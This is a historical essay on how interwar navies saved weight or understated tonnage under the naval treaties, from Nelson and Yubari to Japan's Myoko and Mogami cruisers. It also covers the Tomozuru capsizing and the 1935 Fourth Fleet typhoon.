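*Nelson*'s torpedo protection was inside the hull, in compartments between the side plating and a 1.5-inch steel bulkhead up to 12 feet further in. The outer compartments were empty, and the inner ones were meant to hold water. The gas from a torpedo explosion would expand into the empty space, while the water would slow the splinters and spread the remaining pressure over more of the bulkhead. The navy designed the system to withstand 750 pounds of TNT.

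The protective water in *Nelson* probably weighed about 3,500 tons at most. The usual figure for the ship with full fuel is 37,780 tons, which does not include thousands of tons of protective water. It is the standard displacement plus 3,805 tons of oil and about 660 tons of other liquids and stores. Navypedia gives 41,250 tons "with buoyancy spaces filled". That is 3,470 tons more, but Navypedia does not break down the difference, and some of that weight may have been in other spaces.

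If all of this water had counted, *Nelson*'s standard displacement would have been about 36,800 tons, or 1,800 over the treaty limit. Counting more than 1,687 tons of it would have put the ship over.

The treaty's definition of standard displacement doesn't mention protective water, which may be how the navy justified leaving out the water in *Nelson*'s torpedo protection. Neither Navypedia nor Weapons and Warfare quotes an Admiralty ruling on this. Some accounts say the British delegates, rather than the Americans, won the exclusion of fuel and feedwater, and that *Nelson*'s water-filled compartments were a result. The ship could also sail with the compartments empty. In a reply to a reader, Naval Gazing calls it a "decent dodge" to keep torpedo protection dry most of the time so that the water need not count.

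The argument fits the treaty's purpose poorly. The definition covers everything a ship is meant to carry in war, and the only reason to put water in these compartments was wartime protection. The powers explicitly excluded water for submarines in 1930, so they could have done the same for surface ships, but they never did. They also never closed the gap, so any navy could use it.

Filling the compartments with an extra 3,470 tons would make a hull of *Nelson*'s size sit about 28 inches deeper and raise the power needed for a given speed by about 6 per cent.

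### Armour as part of the hull in *Yūbari*

A hull in waves bends like a beam, and its decks, sides and bottom carry the load. Designers usually made the hull strong enough without armour and then attached the armour to it, so the armour added weight but little strength. Captain Yuzuru Hiraga, a Japanese naval architect, proposed building the armour into the hull so that it also carried part of the load. This let him leave out the plating behind the armour and some of the girders.

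The Japanese navy approved the experimental light cruiser *Yūbari* in October 1921, before the Washington conference met, so the treaty did not prompt the idea. Hiraga wanted a ship with nearly the speed, guns and range of Japan's 5,500-ton cruisers on less than 60 per cent of their displacement. *Yūbari* could fire all six of its 5.5-inch guns to either side, as many as the larger cruisers, which could fire only six of their seven to one side.

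The hull took up 31.2 per cent of *Yūbari*'s displacement, compared with about 38 per cent in the larger ships, and the armour weighed 343 tons, almost twice as much as theirs. But the finished ship was much heavier than its design:

| | Designed | As built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal displacement (tons) | 3,141 | 3,560 |
| Draught | 11 ft 7 in | 12 ft 8 in |
| Speed (knots) | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| Range at 14 knots (nautical miles) | 5,000 | 3,310 |

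The ship was 419 tons, or 13 per cent, overweight, and nobody has explained why. This excess was larger than the saving from the new method, since a hull that took 38 per cent of the displacement would have weighed about 210 to 240 tons more. The method did reduce the hull's share of the weight, and Japan's later heavy cruisers used it, but the weight estimate for the whole ship was badly wrong.

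These figures are normal displacements, not standard ones, but *Yūbari* was far below the 10,000-ton limit by either measure, so the excess broke no treaty. The same percentage excess on a cruiser designed for 10,000 tons would have produced a ship of 11,300 tons.

### Welding and diesels in German ships

Shipyards joined steel plates with rivets, which meant overlapping the plates or covering the joint with a separate strip. If plates six feet wide overlap by five inches along one edge, they need about 7 per cent more steel. Welded plates meet edge to edge, which saves the weight of the overlap or strip and of the rivets.

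The low Versailles limits on its ships gave Germany a strong reason to try welding. The yard used welding extensively on *Emden*, Germany's first large warship after the war, laid down in December 1921. The published accounts give no figure for the weight saved. At about 5,300 tons standard, the ship was some 700 tons under the light cruiser limit, so it did not need welding to comply.

*Emden* was weak for its size because of its gun mountings. The Allied commission that supervised German naval disarmament refused to allow twin turrets, so the ship had eight 5.9-inch guns in single mountings, and only six could fire to the same side. The three ships of the *Königsberg* class, which followed under the same limit, had nine guns in three triple turrets, and all nine could fire to either side. Their mostly welded hulls were too light for the open ocean. A Pacific storm damaged *Karlsruhe* in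 1936, and the ship had to stop at San Diego, where workers reinforced the hull with extra plates.

In April 1927 a British minister said that a representative modern battleship could not be built on 10,000 tons (Hansard, 1927). Less than two years later Germany laid down *Deutschland*, an armoured ship with six 11-inch guns and a nominal displacement of 10,000 tons. The yard welded more than 90 per cent of the hull, which is usually said to have saved 15 per cent of hull weight. If the welded hull weighed 3,300 tons, a riveted one would have weighed about 3,900, a difference of nearly 600 tons. That figure is plausible, but the navy used the saving for armour and guns, and the ship still exceeded 10,000 tons.

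*Deutschland* also had diesel engines instead of steam turbines, which gave it a range of about 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots, or 500 hours at sea. If the ship needed 20,000 horsepower at that speed, a diesel plant burning 0.4 pounds of oil per horsepower-hour would use about 1,800 tons on the voyage. A steam plant burning twice as much per horsepower-hour would use about 3,600 tons.

The fuel saved by using diesels did not reduce *Deutschland*'s standard displacement, which excluded fuel. It included the engines, and a large diesel plant of the period was heavier than steam machinery of the same power. Under the Washington definition, which the Allies let Germany use from 1923, a navy trying only to save treaty tons would have chosen light steam turbines and carried more oil. Diesels made sense for *Deutschland* because they made the loaded ship smaller and let it cruise far from any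 base. They also vibrated badly, and by December 1939 its sister ship *Admiral Graf Spee* needed an engine overhaul after less than four months at sea.

### Stronger steel, hotter steam and bigger turrets

The British were more cautious about welding, which in a warship has to survive heavy shells as well as the weather. On 2 May 1922 they fired 15-inch shells at armour from the former German battleship *Baden*, mounted in an old British ship. Weapons and Warfare reports that any electric welding in the structure broke away.

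For *Nelson*, the British instead replaced the usual high-tensile steel in the decks and torpedo bulkheads with a new, stronger "D" steel. The blog Weapons and Warfare gives its strength as 37 to 43 pounds per square inch, which must be a slip for tons. It also attributes the development of better steel to the 35,000-ton limit, but gives no figure for the weight saved. For example, a plate that only has to resist being pulled apart can be about a tenth thinner if the steel is a tenth stronger, which would save around 100 tons in 1,000. Stronger steel is no stiffer, however, so a thin plate buckles more easily when the hull's bending compresses it. Designers then have to add stiffeners, whose weight offsets part of the saving.

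Machinery became lighter in two ways. *Yūbari* used destroyer machinery, enlarged by an extra shaft, an extra turbine set and four more boilers, to produce 57,900 horsepower. Destroyer engines were light because their builders accepted high speeds and thin parts that wore out sooner. Later designers raised the pressure and temperature of the steam. Hotter steam carries more energy per pound, so the boilers, pipes and turbines can be smaller. *Nelson*'s boilers worked at 250 pounds per square inch. American ships of the late 1930s used around 600 and were reliable, while German destroyers of the same period used about 1,000 and broke down often.

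Putting more guns in each turret saves armour, because every turret stands on a barbette, an armoured cylinder that reaches down into the ship. A barbette 35 feet across, 20 feet high and 15 inches thick weighs about 590 tons. *Nelson* needed three of these for nine guns. A ship with twin turrets would need four barbettes for only eight guns, and a longer citadel to cover the extra magazine.

*Nelson*'s triple mountings weighed about 1,500 tons each and pressed too hard on the edges of the track on which the turret turned. The designers had preferred twin mountings, which the navy knew well. Captain T. H. Binney, who commanded the ship, thought critics overlooked how much armour the triple turret saved. Its main drawback, he wrote, was that the crew had to load the three guns together but could not fire them together. He thought the mounting had proved itself in October 1929, when an experienced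 crew loaded and fired 33 rounds without mishap. Weapons and Warfare, however, says the mountings improved with new rollers but were never free of trouble in prolonged firing.

Britain went further in the *King George V* class, with two quadruple turrets and one twin. The quadruple turrets were complicated and broke down during the pursuit of the *Bismarck* in May 1941. France copied *Nelson*'s placement of all the main guns forward but used two quadruple turrets, so a single hit could disable half of a French battleship's main guns.

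### Stronger ships under the same limit

Small weight savings elsewhere in the ship mattered because guns, ammunition and armour made up only a small part of it. In the 10,000-ton cruiser used earlier to illustrate the fuel rule, the hull, machinery, crew and stores weigh 7,500 tons, and the guns, ammunition and armour weigh 2,500 tons. Cutting the first group by 5 per cent would free 375 tons, enough to increase the second by 15 per cent. Reducing the hull from 38 per cent of the ship to *Yūbari*'s 31.2 per cent would free 680 tons, enough for a 27 per cent increase.

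The effect over time shows in two battleships designed about fifteen years apart:

| | *Nelson* (1927) | *North Carolina* (1941) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard displacement (tons) | 33,313 | about 36,600 |
| Main guns | Nine 16-inch | Nine 16-inch |
| Horsepower | 45,000 | 121,000 |
| Speed (knots) | 23 | 28 |
| Thickest belt (inches) | 14 | 12 |

*North Carolina* had 2.7 times the power of the British *Nelson* on 10 per cent more weight. This was not a pure gain, since the American ship had a thinner armour belt and was 3,300 tons heavier. But both ships had a nominal limit of 35,000 tons, and in 1922 British designers had to give up speed to fit nine 16-inch guns within it.

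The treaties limited the weight of fleets, but a navy could still become stronger by replacing an old battleship with a new one of the same tonnage. Navies with better steelmakers and engine builders gained more from each replacement. Equal tonnages for Britain and the United States guaranteed equal strength only if their designers were equally good. Gains in strength within the tonnage limits were legal, and the treaties gave every navy a reason to pursue them.

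Ships built to save weight also cost more per ton. *Nelson* cost about 7.5 million pounds, or 225 pounds per ton, while the battlecruiser *Hood*, finished in 1920, cost about 6 million, or 146 per ton at its treaty weight. New guns and turrets and changes in prices explain part of the difference, so it can't all be put down to saving weight. *Nelson*'s turret machinery, built of lighter materials and fitted with many safety devices, also needed regular servicing throughout the ship's life.

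*Nelson*'s weight savings left other parts exposed. The 6-inch gun turrets had only about an inch of armour. On 27 September 1941 an Italian aircraft's torpedo hit the unprotected hull ahead of the citadel and tore a hole 30 feet by 15, which let in about 3,700 tons of water. Repairs took months. In June 1944 two mines went off near the ship, one under the hull. According to Weapons and Warfare, their charges were twice as large as the protection was designed to resist, but the damage was limited.

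The unused tonnage proved useful later. By January 1945 *Nelson*'s standard displacement had grown to 37,000 tons, mostly through extra anti-aircraft guns and equipment, and it still had all nine main guns. *Yūbari* had no such room. The Japanese navy added ballast in 1924 and again in 1934, when it also strengthened the hull and removed the equipment for storing mines. During the war the navy removed two of the ship's six main guns to make room for anti-aircraft weapons.

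## Japan's declared and actual tonnages

*Yūbari* was 13 per cent over its design weight, but it was too small for this to break a treaty. Japan's next cruisers, which also had armour built into the hull, exceeded their design weights by similar proportions. From 1928 they were large enough that the excess put them over the 10,000-ton limit. Japan declared all of them at or below that limit.

The table shows standard displacements in long tons. The completed weights are estimates.

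| Class | Ships | Completed | Declared (tons) | Designed (tons) | Completed weight (tons) | Excess over declared (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Furutaka* | 2 | 1926 | 7,100 | 7,100 | about 7,950 | 850 |
| *Myōkō* | 4 | 1928–29 | 10,000 | 10,000, then about 10,500 | 11,250–11,450 | 1,250–1,450 |
| *Takao* | 4 | 1932 | 9,850 | unclear | 10,900–11,400 | 1,050–1,550 |
| *Mogami* (first two) | 2 | 1935 | 8,500 | 9,500 | 10,900–11,100 | 2,400–2,600 |
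| *Mogami* (last two) | 2 | 1937 | 8,500 | 9,500 | about 11,200 | 2,700 |

The main study in English is Eric Lacroix and Linton Wells's *Japanese Cruisers of the Pacific War* (1997), and many later accounts draw on it. The completed weight for *Furutaka* comes from a weaker source, Fleet of Freedom's *Furutaka*, but it fits Lacroix and Wells's finding that the sister ship *Kako* was more than 900 tons over its design weight.

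### Standard weight and trial weight

Japanese designers worked with "trial displacement", the weight with about two-thirds of the fuel and other supplies on board, measured in tonnes. For these cruisers it was roughly 1,700 tonnes more than standard displacement. Comparing a ship's trial weight with its declared standard weight therefore greatly exaggerates the cheating.

*Nachi*, the first of the *Myōkō* class to be finished, displaced 13,338 tonnes (13,127 tons) on trial, 31 per cent more than the declared 10,000 tons. But the designed trial displacement was already 11,850 tonnes (11,663 tons), which is 1,663 tons more than the designed standard displacement. Subtracting the same 1,663 tons from the actual trial displacement gives about 11,450 tons standard. Weapons and Warfare gives about 11,250, apparently by raising 10,000 in the same proportion as the trial displacement, which scales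 up the fuel as well. On either figure, the excess was 12 to 15 per cent. Another published standard displacement for the class, 11,633 tons, may be a copying error, since it is only 30 tons below the designed trial displacement.

For the *Takao* class, *Takao class heavy cruisers*, a data sheet on a website about the Japanese army and navy, lists 9,850 tons standard and 12,781 tonnes on trial. The difference is about 2,770 tonnes, but the two-thirds load of oil carried on trial weighed only 1,713 tonnes. For the ships after their 1940 refit, the same sheet shows a difference of about 1,200 tonnes between standard and trial displacement. Subtracting 1,713 or 1,200 tonnes from the original trial displacement gives a standard displacement of about 10,900 or 11,400 tons. The declared 9,850 tons was therefore at least 1,000 tons too low.

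The mix-up also affects *Mogami*. World War II Database's *Mogami* lists 11,169 tons as the standard displacement, while other accounts give the same number as the ship's trial weight. If it is a trial weight in tonnes, subtracting two-thirds of the oil leaves almost exactly the designers' estimate of 9,500 tons, so it is probably the planned trial weight. The finished ship's actual standard displacement was also about 11,000 tons.

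Ships sometimes ran their trials at less than their trial displacement. According to Weapons and Warfare, the navy ran the *Myōkō* class's speed trials at 12,350 tonnes, when the ships should have weighed about 13,300. All four reached 35 knots in this light condition, but only two exceeded the designed 35.5.

### Overruns and additions

The *Furutaka* class is the clearest case of an ordinary overrun, because Japan had nothing to gain by hiding it. Total cruiser tonnage was not limited before 1930, and at 7,950 tons the ships were far below the limit for an individual cruiser. Navypedia dates Hiraga's design to the summer of 1921, half a year before the Washington Treaty, so the 7,500 tons it gives for the design must be on an older measure.

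The *Myōkō* class began as a legal design, a cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons with ten 200 mm (7.9-inch) guns, which the navy approved in August 1923. Hiraga had persuaded the Naval General Staff, which set the requirements for new ships, to drop the torpedo tubes because he thought torpedoes inside the hull, above the engine rooms, would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. After Lieutenant Commander Kikuo Fujimoto took over the design, the navy's torpedo branch got the tubes put back. The staff also added two anti-aircraft guns, then larger torpedo mountings and more living space.

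The Naval General Staff calculated that these changes would add 500 tonnes, bringing the trial weight to 12,350. *Nachi* came out at 13,338, so its total excess of 1,488 tonnes has two parts:

- 500 tonnes, about a third, came from the additions. The staff knew about these in advance.
- 988 tonnes, about two-thirds, came from the builders and designers missing the revised estimate by 8 per cent.

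Weapons and Warfare concludes that the staff "knowingly exceeded" the treaty limit, which is right for the first part of the excess. The overrun looks unintended, because it only harmed the ships, cutting their range from 8,000 nautical miles to about 7,000 and putting more of the armour belt underwater. Weapons and Warfare puts the increase in draught at almost four feet, but 1,488 tonnes would increase the draught of a hull this size by only about 22 inches. The four-foot figure probably compares the ship in two different loading conditions.

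By the time the navy finished *Nachi* in November 1928, it had good reason to expect an overrun. *Yūbari* had been 13 per cent overweight in 1923 and *Furutaka* about 12 per cent in 1926. To allow for a 12 per cent overrun, the designers would have had to aim for about 8,900 tons. The Americans left such a margin and ended up with cruisers of 9,100 tons. The Japanese aimed for the 10,000-ton limit, added 500 tonnes and kept the ships as they were.

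The navy then repeated the design in the *Takao* class, which Navypedia describes as an "advanced Myoko", with thicker armour beside the magazines, a second catapult and a third seaplane. Planned weight savings from stronger steel, aluminium and welding did not bring the *Takao*s down to 10,000 tons. The plans were ready in 1926, before the navy had launched any of the *Myoko*s. The US Navy made the same mistake with the *Northampton*s, but its ships came out too light.

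### What the excess was worth

The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers. This is exactly the total of eight ships of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100, so the negotiators built Japan's declared weights into the treaty. If the two later ships of the *Aoba* class weighed the same as the *Furutaka*s, the twelve cruisers actually totaled between 120,000 and 123,000 tons.

Japan's declared tonnage was 60 per cent of the American tonnage. By actual weight, it had about 70 per cent of the Americans' 172,425 tons, the share it had demanded at Washington and Geneva. Nobody planned this result, since half the difference came from overruns and some from American caution, but the Japanese navy benefited from it. The extra weight did not all add fighting power, because part of it was hull steel that the designers had failed to estimate.

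### *Mogami*

Under the same treaty, Japan could build no more heavy cruisers, but it could still build light cruisers to replace old ones. According to Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers*, it had 50,955 tons for these replacements until the end of 1936. The Naval General Staff divided this tonnage into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, leaving 55 tons unused.

The staff wanted each *Mogami*-class cruiser to reach 37 knots and carry twelve torpedo tubes and fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. The armour had to protect the magazines against 8-inch shells and the machinery against 6.1-inch shells. These demands were stricter than those for the 10,000-ton cruisers. The American *Brooklyn* class, also designed for fifteen 6-inch guns, used the full 10,000 tons and was more than four knots slower. Raising the speed from 32.5 to 37 knots takes nearly 50 per cent more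 power, and *Mogami*'s engines produced 152,000 horsepower, compared with 100,000 for the *Brooklyn*s.

Fujimoto's team welded much of the hull to save weight, but the design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, the year the yards laid the first two keels. The declared figure of 8,500 tons was therefore false before any structural problems appeared. It came from dividing a tonnage allowance by the number of ships the navy wanted.

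*Mogami* was heavier still when the navy commissioned it in July 1935. Navypedia's main table repeats 8,500 tons as its standard displacement but gives 13,758 at full load. It also gives *Suzuya*, the third ship, 11,200 standard and 13,881 full. If both ships carried about the same fuel and water, *Mogami* weighed 10,900 to 11,100 tons standard. The steps from there can be set out as follows, with 11,000 as a round figure:

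| Stage | Standard displacement (tons) | Added (tons) | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared | 8,500 | | Division of the treaty allowance |
| Design, 1931 | 9,500 | 1,000 | Staff requirements |
| Completed, 1935 | about 11,000 | 1,500 | Overrun and changes during building |
| Rebuilt by 1938, rearmed 1939–40 | 12,400 | 1,400 | Strengthening, bulges, new guns |

The light hull was too weak and deformed on trials. After storm damage, the navy replaced many of the welds with rivets, strengthened the main girders and fitted large bulges for stability. It held back *Suzuya* and *Kumano* until October 1937 to make the same changes. The speed fell to 35 knots.

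At 11,000 tons, *Mogami* exceeded both her declared weight and the limit for any cruiser. That made her legally a capital ship, which Japan had no right to build in 1935. Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limits. The figures support this, since the class exceeded its declared weight by about 30 per cent, twice the excess of the earlier heavy cruisers.

The false weight also made room for more ships. Japan's 50,955 tons would have covered only five cruisers at the designers' 9,500 tons each, or four at 11,000. Yards laid down the fifth and sixth ships, *Tone* and *Chikuma*, in 1934 and 1935. Because of the delays, only *Mogami* and *Mikuma* were complete when the total took effect on 31 December 1936. Japan may therefore not have exceeded its light cruiser total on that date, although the programme it had started could not fit within the limit.

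From the beginning, the staff required turrets that the yards could quickly exchange for twin 8-inch ones. In 1939 and 1940 the navy fitted ten 8-inch guns in each of the four ships, which raised the weight of a full salvo from about 1,850 pounds to 2,770. This broke no treaty, because the official print of the 1930 treaty at the National Library of New Zealand defines the two classes by the gun a cruiser is "carrying", not by what its turret rings could take, and Japan was free of all limits when it made the exchange. The preparation was still a way to get four more heavy cruisers than the twelve allowed once the treaty expired. *Tone* and *Chikuma* entered service with 8-inch guns from the start, at about 11,200 tons.

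### Who knew

The Naval General Staff knew the *Myōkō* class would exceed the limit, because it had calculated the extra weight itself. The designers knew in 1931 that *Mogami* would weigh at least 1,000 tons more than the declared figure. After each ship's trials, the yards and the navy's technical department also had measured weights.

Hiraga no longer led the design work but kept himself informed. The University of Tokyo's catalogue entry *Mogami Trial* covers fifteen handwritten sheets of *Mogami*'s particulars that bear his seal. The university also holds a separate sheet of the ship's figures marked secret.

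It is less clear who outside the navy knew the true tonnages. By April 1930, when Japan's delegates signed a treaty based on 10,000-ton cruisers, all four *Myōkō*s had been in service for at least seven months, so the delegation's naval advisers could have known the trial results. Neither Weapons and Warfare nor Navypedia names anyone who ordered the false figures or says whether the cabinet or the diplomats knew.

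Japan did not have to report the *Myōkō*s. Under the 1930 treaty it had to send the other powers a completion report for the *Takao*s in 1932 and two reports each for *Mogami* and *Mikuma*, one at the start of construction and one on completion. A wrong figure in the first report could be an honest estimate, but by the second the navy had the finished ship and its trial weights. The declared tonnages never changed, and *Mogami Class* (Division of Naval Intelligence, October 1942), an American recognition sheet, still listed 8,500 tons as "official" next to a much higher estimate.

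Japan kept the declared weight even after weighing the ship. An optimistic designer or a staff that asked for more than the design could fit may explain why the ship was too heavy, but not that decision. The government could have reported the excess, as the Americans did when they corrected the weight of *New Mexico*, or removed guns until the ship was legal. Either step would have reduced its available tonnage or the ship's fighting power, and no other state could come aboard to check the weight.

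### *Ryūjō*

Japan planned the aircraft carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons under the Washington Treaty's exemption for small carriers, so the ship would not have counted toward Japan's carrier total. Japan laid the keel in November 1929, but the London treaty ended the exemption five months later. According to NavWeaps' text of the treaty, it also banned guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less. This limit did not affect *Ryūjō*, whose largest guns were 5-inch.

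While *Ryūjō* was under construction, the Japanese navy doubled its aircraft from 24 to 48, which required a second hangar on top of the first. Published standard displacements for the finished ship range from 8,000 tons to a little over 10,000, and some of the higher figures include fuel. The lowest figure is hard to believe, given the added hangar. Under the Washington treaty, *Ryūjō* only had to stay below 10,000 tons to be exempt from Japan's carrier limit. The London treaty of 1930 ended that exemption, so every ton left out of the declaration was a ton Japan could use for another carrier.

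### Rebuilt battleships and *Yamato*

Japan could not replace its old battleships, so it rebuilt them. The Washington treaty allowed each rebuilt ship to gain up to 3,000 tons. The first round of rebuilding began with the battlecruiser *Haruna* in 1924, and Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes it as within the treaty's terms. The ships gained deck armour and underwater protection but kept their engines, so they became slower.

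Osprey Publishing reports that the powers informally agreed at London in 1930 to allow more extensive modernisation than the Washington Treaty had envisaged. Japan began a second, more radical round of rebuilds that year with *Fusō* and *Yamashiro*, and later rebuilt its other battleships in the same way. *Nagato* received new boilers and became about 38 feet longer and 13 feet wider. Its standard displacement in 1936 was 38,500 tons (39,120 tonnes). Years later, the US Army manual *Identification of Japanese Naval Vessels* still gave the declared figure of 32,720 tons for the class.

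The increase was about 5,800 tons, nearly twice the 3,000-ton allowance. It was still 4,700 tons when measured from the 33,800 tons in the Washington Treaty's list, which used an older scale that probably included some fuel. The informal agreement may excuse the new boilers and the longer hull, but Osprey Publishing does not mention any change to the allowance, which bound Japan until the end of 1936.

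No treaty limit applied to *Yamato*, which Japan laid down in November 1937, ten months after its obligations ended. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) traces the idea back to the time of the 1930 London treaty. The treaties did not restrict design work, and the navy went through a long series of plans before settling on the one it called A-140F6. The resulting battleship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan was not required to report the ship to other powers and did not do so. The American manual listed Japan's new battleships as "over 40,000 tons" with 16-inch guns, and noted that the data were unofficial.

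## The Tomozuru capsizing and the Fourth Fleet Incident

The Japanese navy put heavy weapons on the light hulls of its small ships as well as its cruisers. On 12 March 1934 the new torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm, and 100 men died. Eighteen months later a typhoon tore the bows off two destroyers during fleet manoeuvres. From the capsizing until the end of 1938 the navy worked to make its ships more stable and stronger, which also made them heavier.

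### How a ship stays upright

A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes upwards through the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship leans, the underwater part changes shape and the upward push moves towards the lower side. The two forces then act some distance apart and turn the ship back towards upright. Naval architects call this distance the righting lever.

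righting moment = displacement × righting lever

At small angles of heel, the righting lever depends on the metacentric height, which falls by as much as the centre of gravity rises. As the ship leans further, the lever grows to a maximum and then shrinks. It reaches zero at an angle called the range of stability, beyond which the ship's own weight turns it over.

According to Kojima's *A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru* (2021), the Tomozuru weighed 737 tonnes with supplies on board and had a metacentric height of 0.70 metres, a maximum righting lever of 28 centimetres and a range of stability of 64 degrees.

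On a ship this light, a 20-tonne gun mounting placed five metres above the centre of gravity raises that centre by 13 centimetres, nearly a fifth of the metacentric height. On a 13,000-tonne cruiser the same mounting raises it by less than one centimetre. High mountings and bridges also catch the wind. Fuel in the bottom of the hull lowers the centre of gravity, so the treaty's standard condition, with all the ammunition aboard and no fuel, is close to the one in which a small warship is least stable.

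### The *Chidori* class

In 1931 the Japanese naval staff wanted destroyers of 1,400 tons and 1,000 tons. The navy built the larger type but cancelled the smaller because it would have exceeded the London treaty's limit on total destroyer tonnage. Instead, the navy planned twenty torpedo boats of the *Chidori* class, which were small enough to qualify for the treaty's exemption for ships of 600 tons or less.

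These boats were to do a small destroyer's work in coastal waters. The staff asked for a speed of 30 knots, a range of 3,000 nautical miles at 14 knots, three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. According to Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a case study in a Japanese database of engineering failures, the designers used welding, light alloys and lighter machinery to reduce the weight to 527 tons. But the guns had the same kind of mounting as a full-sized destroyer's, and the weapons took up more than a fifth of the ship's displacement.

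The Maizuru navy yard weighed *Chidori*, the first of the class, after launching it in April 1933. The ship was 30 tons heavier than planned, and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher. At a lean of 40 degrees, that rise shortens the righting lever by about 19 centimetres. The yard reported to headquarters that the ship was not stable enough, and the navy decided to deal with the problem after the trials.

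In trials that autumn, *Chidori* rolled more than 30 degrees while turning at 28 knots with the rudder at 15 degrees. The crew abandoned the next test, a turn with the rudder at 35 degrees. After the yard added bulges to the sides, the ship completed that turn with a roll of 20 degrees. It then completed two days of fast steaming and a trial in a wind of 15 metres per second, and the navy accepted it in November. *Tomozuru* received the same bulges and entered service on 24 February 1934.

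### The night of 12 March

*Tomozuru* left the Sasebo area at 1:00 a.m. with *Chidori* to practise torpedo attacks on the light cruiser *Tatsuta*. The weather worsened, and *Tatsuta* called off the exercise at 3:25. At 4:12 the light signals from *Tomozuru* stopped. Searchers found the ship upside down but afloat that afternoon, and *Tatsuta* towed it to Sasebo with men still alive inside. Thirteen of the 113 on board survived. The press dispatch *Three Survivors* reported that two others drowned as rescuers got them out through a hatch.

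A board of inquiry under Admiral Kichisaburō Nomura reported on 2 April that the Tomozuru had lacked stability. Nobody has seriously disputed this, but accounts differ on what capsized it. The Tomozuru case study points to waves that matched the ship's natural roll period. In *Capsize and Stability*, Brown, a senior British naval architect, writes that the ship "just blew over" because it had too many weapons and too much area exposed to the wind.

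Kojima calculated whether *Tomozuru* should have capsized in the reported conditions. He took these from a history of Japanese shipbuilding, which describes the ship steaming at 14 knots with the wind and waves coming from behind on the right and the rudder held over to keep it on course. He assumed a roll of 39 degrees, the largest recorded by *Chidori*, which was 500 metres ahead, and compared the energy of that roll with the energy the righting lever could absorb. The lever could absorb 9.7 units and the roll had only 8.0, so the ship should have stayed upright.

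When the navy docked *Tomozuru*, it found the rudder at 32.5 degrees, far more than the ship needed to hold its course. Kojima infers that the ship broached, meaning that a wave from behind swung it side-on to the sea. The longest waves that night were probably about 1.8 times the ship's length, close to the ratio at which broaching is most likely. With wind and waves from the side, the ship failed his test, 8.1 against 8.6. He cannot tell whether the force of the turn or the wind and waves finally capsized the ship, but he argues that the choice of course should be discussed as well as the design.

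His figures may overstate the ship's stability. He assumes that it was loaded much as on its trials, with a centre of gravity 1.1 metres above the water. According to the Tomozuru case study, it was low on fuel and water but carrying all its torpedoes, with a centre of gravity more than 1.3 metres above the water and a range of stability below 50 degrees. In that state the ship might have failed even the easier test. The navy later adopted a minimum safety index of 1.0, and *Tomozuru* scored 0.483.

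### Whether the ships were exempt

The published standard displacement of the class was 535 tons, 65 below the limit for exempt ships. This is hard to believe, because *Tomozuru* weighed 737 tonnes with supplies on board and its full load of oil was only about 152 tonnes. Navypedia lists the 737 tonnes as full load, which leaves 576 tons without the oil. Kojima treats it as the trial weight, which for Japanese ships included about two-thirds of the fuel. Subtracting that much oil leaves 626 tons, which would make *Tomozuru* a destroyer under the treaty. Subtracting reserve feedwater would lower both figures a little. Another published figure has *Chidori* 92 tonnes over its design weight on trial, or about 618 tons, which fits Kojima's reading.

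The evidence is stronger for the rebuilt ships. The navy replaced the 5-inch guns with lighter 4.7-inch ones, removed two of the four torpedo tubes and lowered the bridge by one level. According to Navypedia, this removed more than 60 tons of weapons from each ship, and the yard added 98 tons of ballast. The full-load displacement rose from 737 to 815 and the published standard displacement from 535 to 600, exactly the limit for an exempt ship. If the 815 is in tonnes, subtracting a full load of oil still leaves 652 tons. To bring that down to 600, the ship would also have had to carry 53 tonnes of reserve feedwater, which is a great deal for a vessel of this size.

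Ballast counted toward standard displacement because the definition excluded only fuel and reserve feedwater. A ton of iron in the bottom of the hull therefore used up as much treaty tonnage as a ton of guns. A designer working up to a limit had to give up weapons to make the ship safer, or else understate its weight.

The navy cancelled the other sixteen *Chidori*s and designed the *Ōtori* class to replace them. The new ships had three 4.7-inch guns and three torpedo tubes, one tube more than the rebuilt *Chidori*s, and displaced 840 tons. Some of the extra weight went into greater range and more powerful engines rather than stability. The first entered service in 1936, while the treaty was still in force, and at 840 tons Japan should have counted it as a destroyer.

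### The typhoon of September 1935

For its 1935 manoeuvres the navy assembled a temporary Fourth Fleet as part of the opposing side. On 26 September a typhoon caught it about 250 miles east of northern Honshu. The destroyers *Hatsuyuki* and *Yūgiri* lost their bows forward of the bridge, with 51 men inside. According to Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, every ship in the storm suffered some damage:

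- The sea smashed the bridge of the destroyer *Mutsuki* and crushed part of the flight deck of the carrier *Hōshō*.
- Waves also broke walls around the bridge of the carrier *Ryūjō*, which had a low bow.
- The welded bow of the cruiser *Mogami* already had wrinkles in its plating, and they grew until the main structure began to fail.
- Rivets worked loose in the middle of the heavy cruiser *Myōkō*.
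- The submarine tender *Taigei* rolled more than 50 degrees, and water got in and put an electric motor out of action.

*Hatsuyuki* and *Yūgiri* were large destroyers of the Special, or *Fubuki*, class. Following the usual method of the time, their designers calculated how much the hull would bend on a wave as long as the ship and one-twentieth as high, and kept the stress in the steel far below the breaking point. For a ship about 115 metres long, that wave was less than six metres high. In the typhoon, the heavy cruiser *Nachi* recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, about one-tenth as high as they were long.

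The inquiry recalculated the stresses for a wave whose height was one-tenth of its length, and found that they rose by 45 per cent amidships and by 69 per cent near the bow. Stress was highest when the ship lay between two crests, which made the middle sag and compressed the deck. On most ships the stress falls off sharply toward the ends, but the Special class had thinner lengthwise stiffening there to save weight, so the stress near the bow was as high as amidships. The finished ships were also considerably heavier than planned. The deck plates wrinkled and then buckled, and after repeated pitching they cracked right through.

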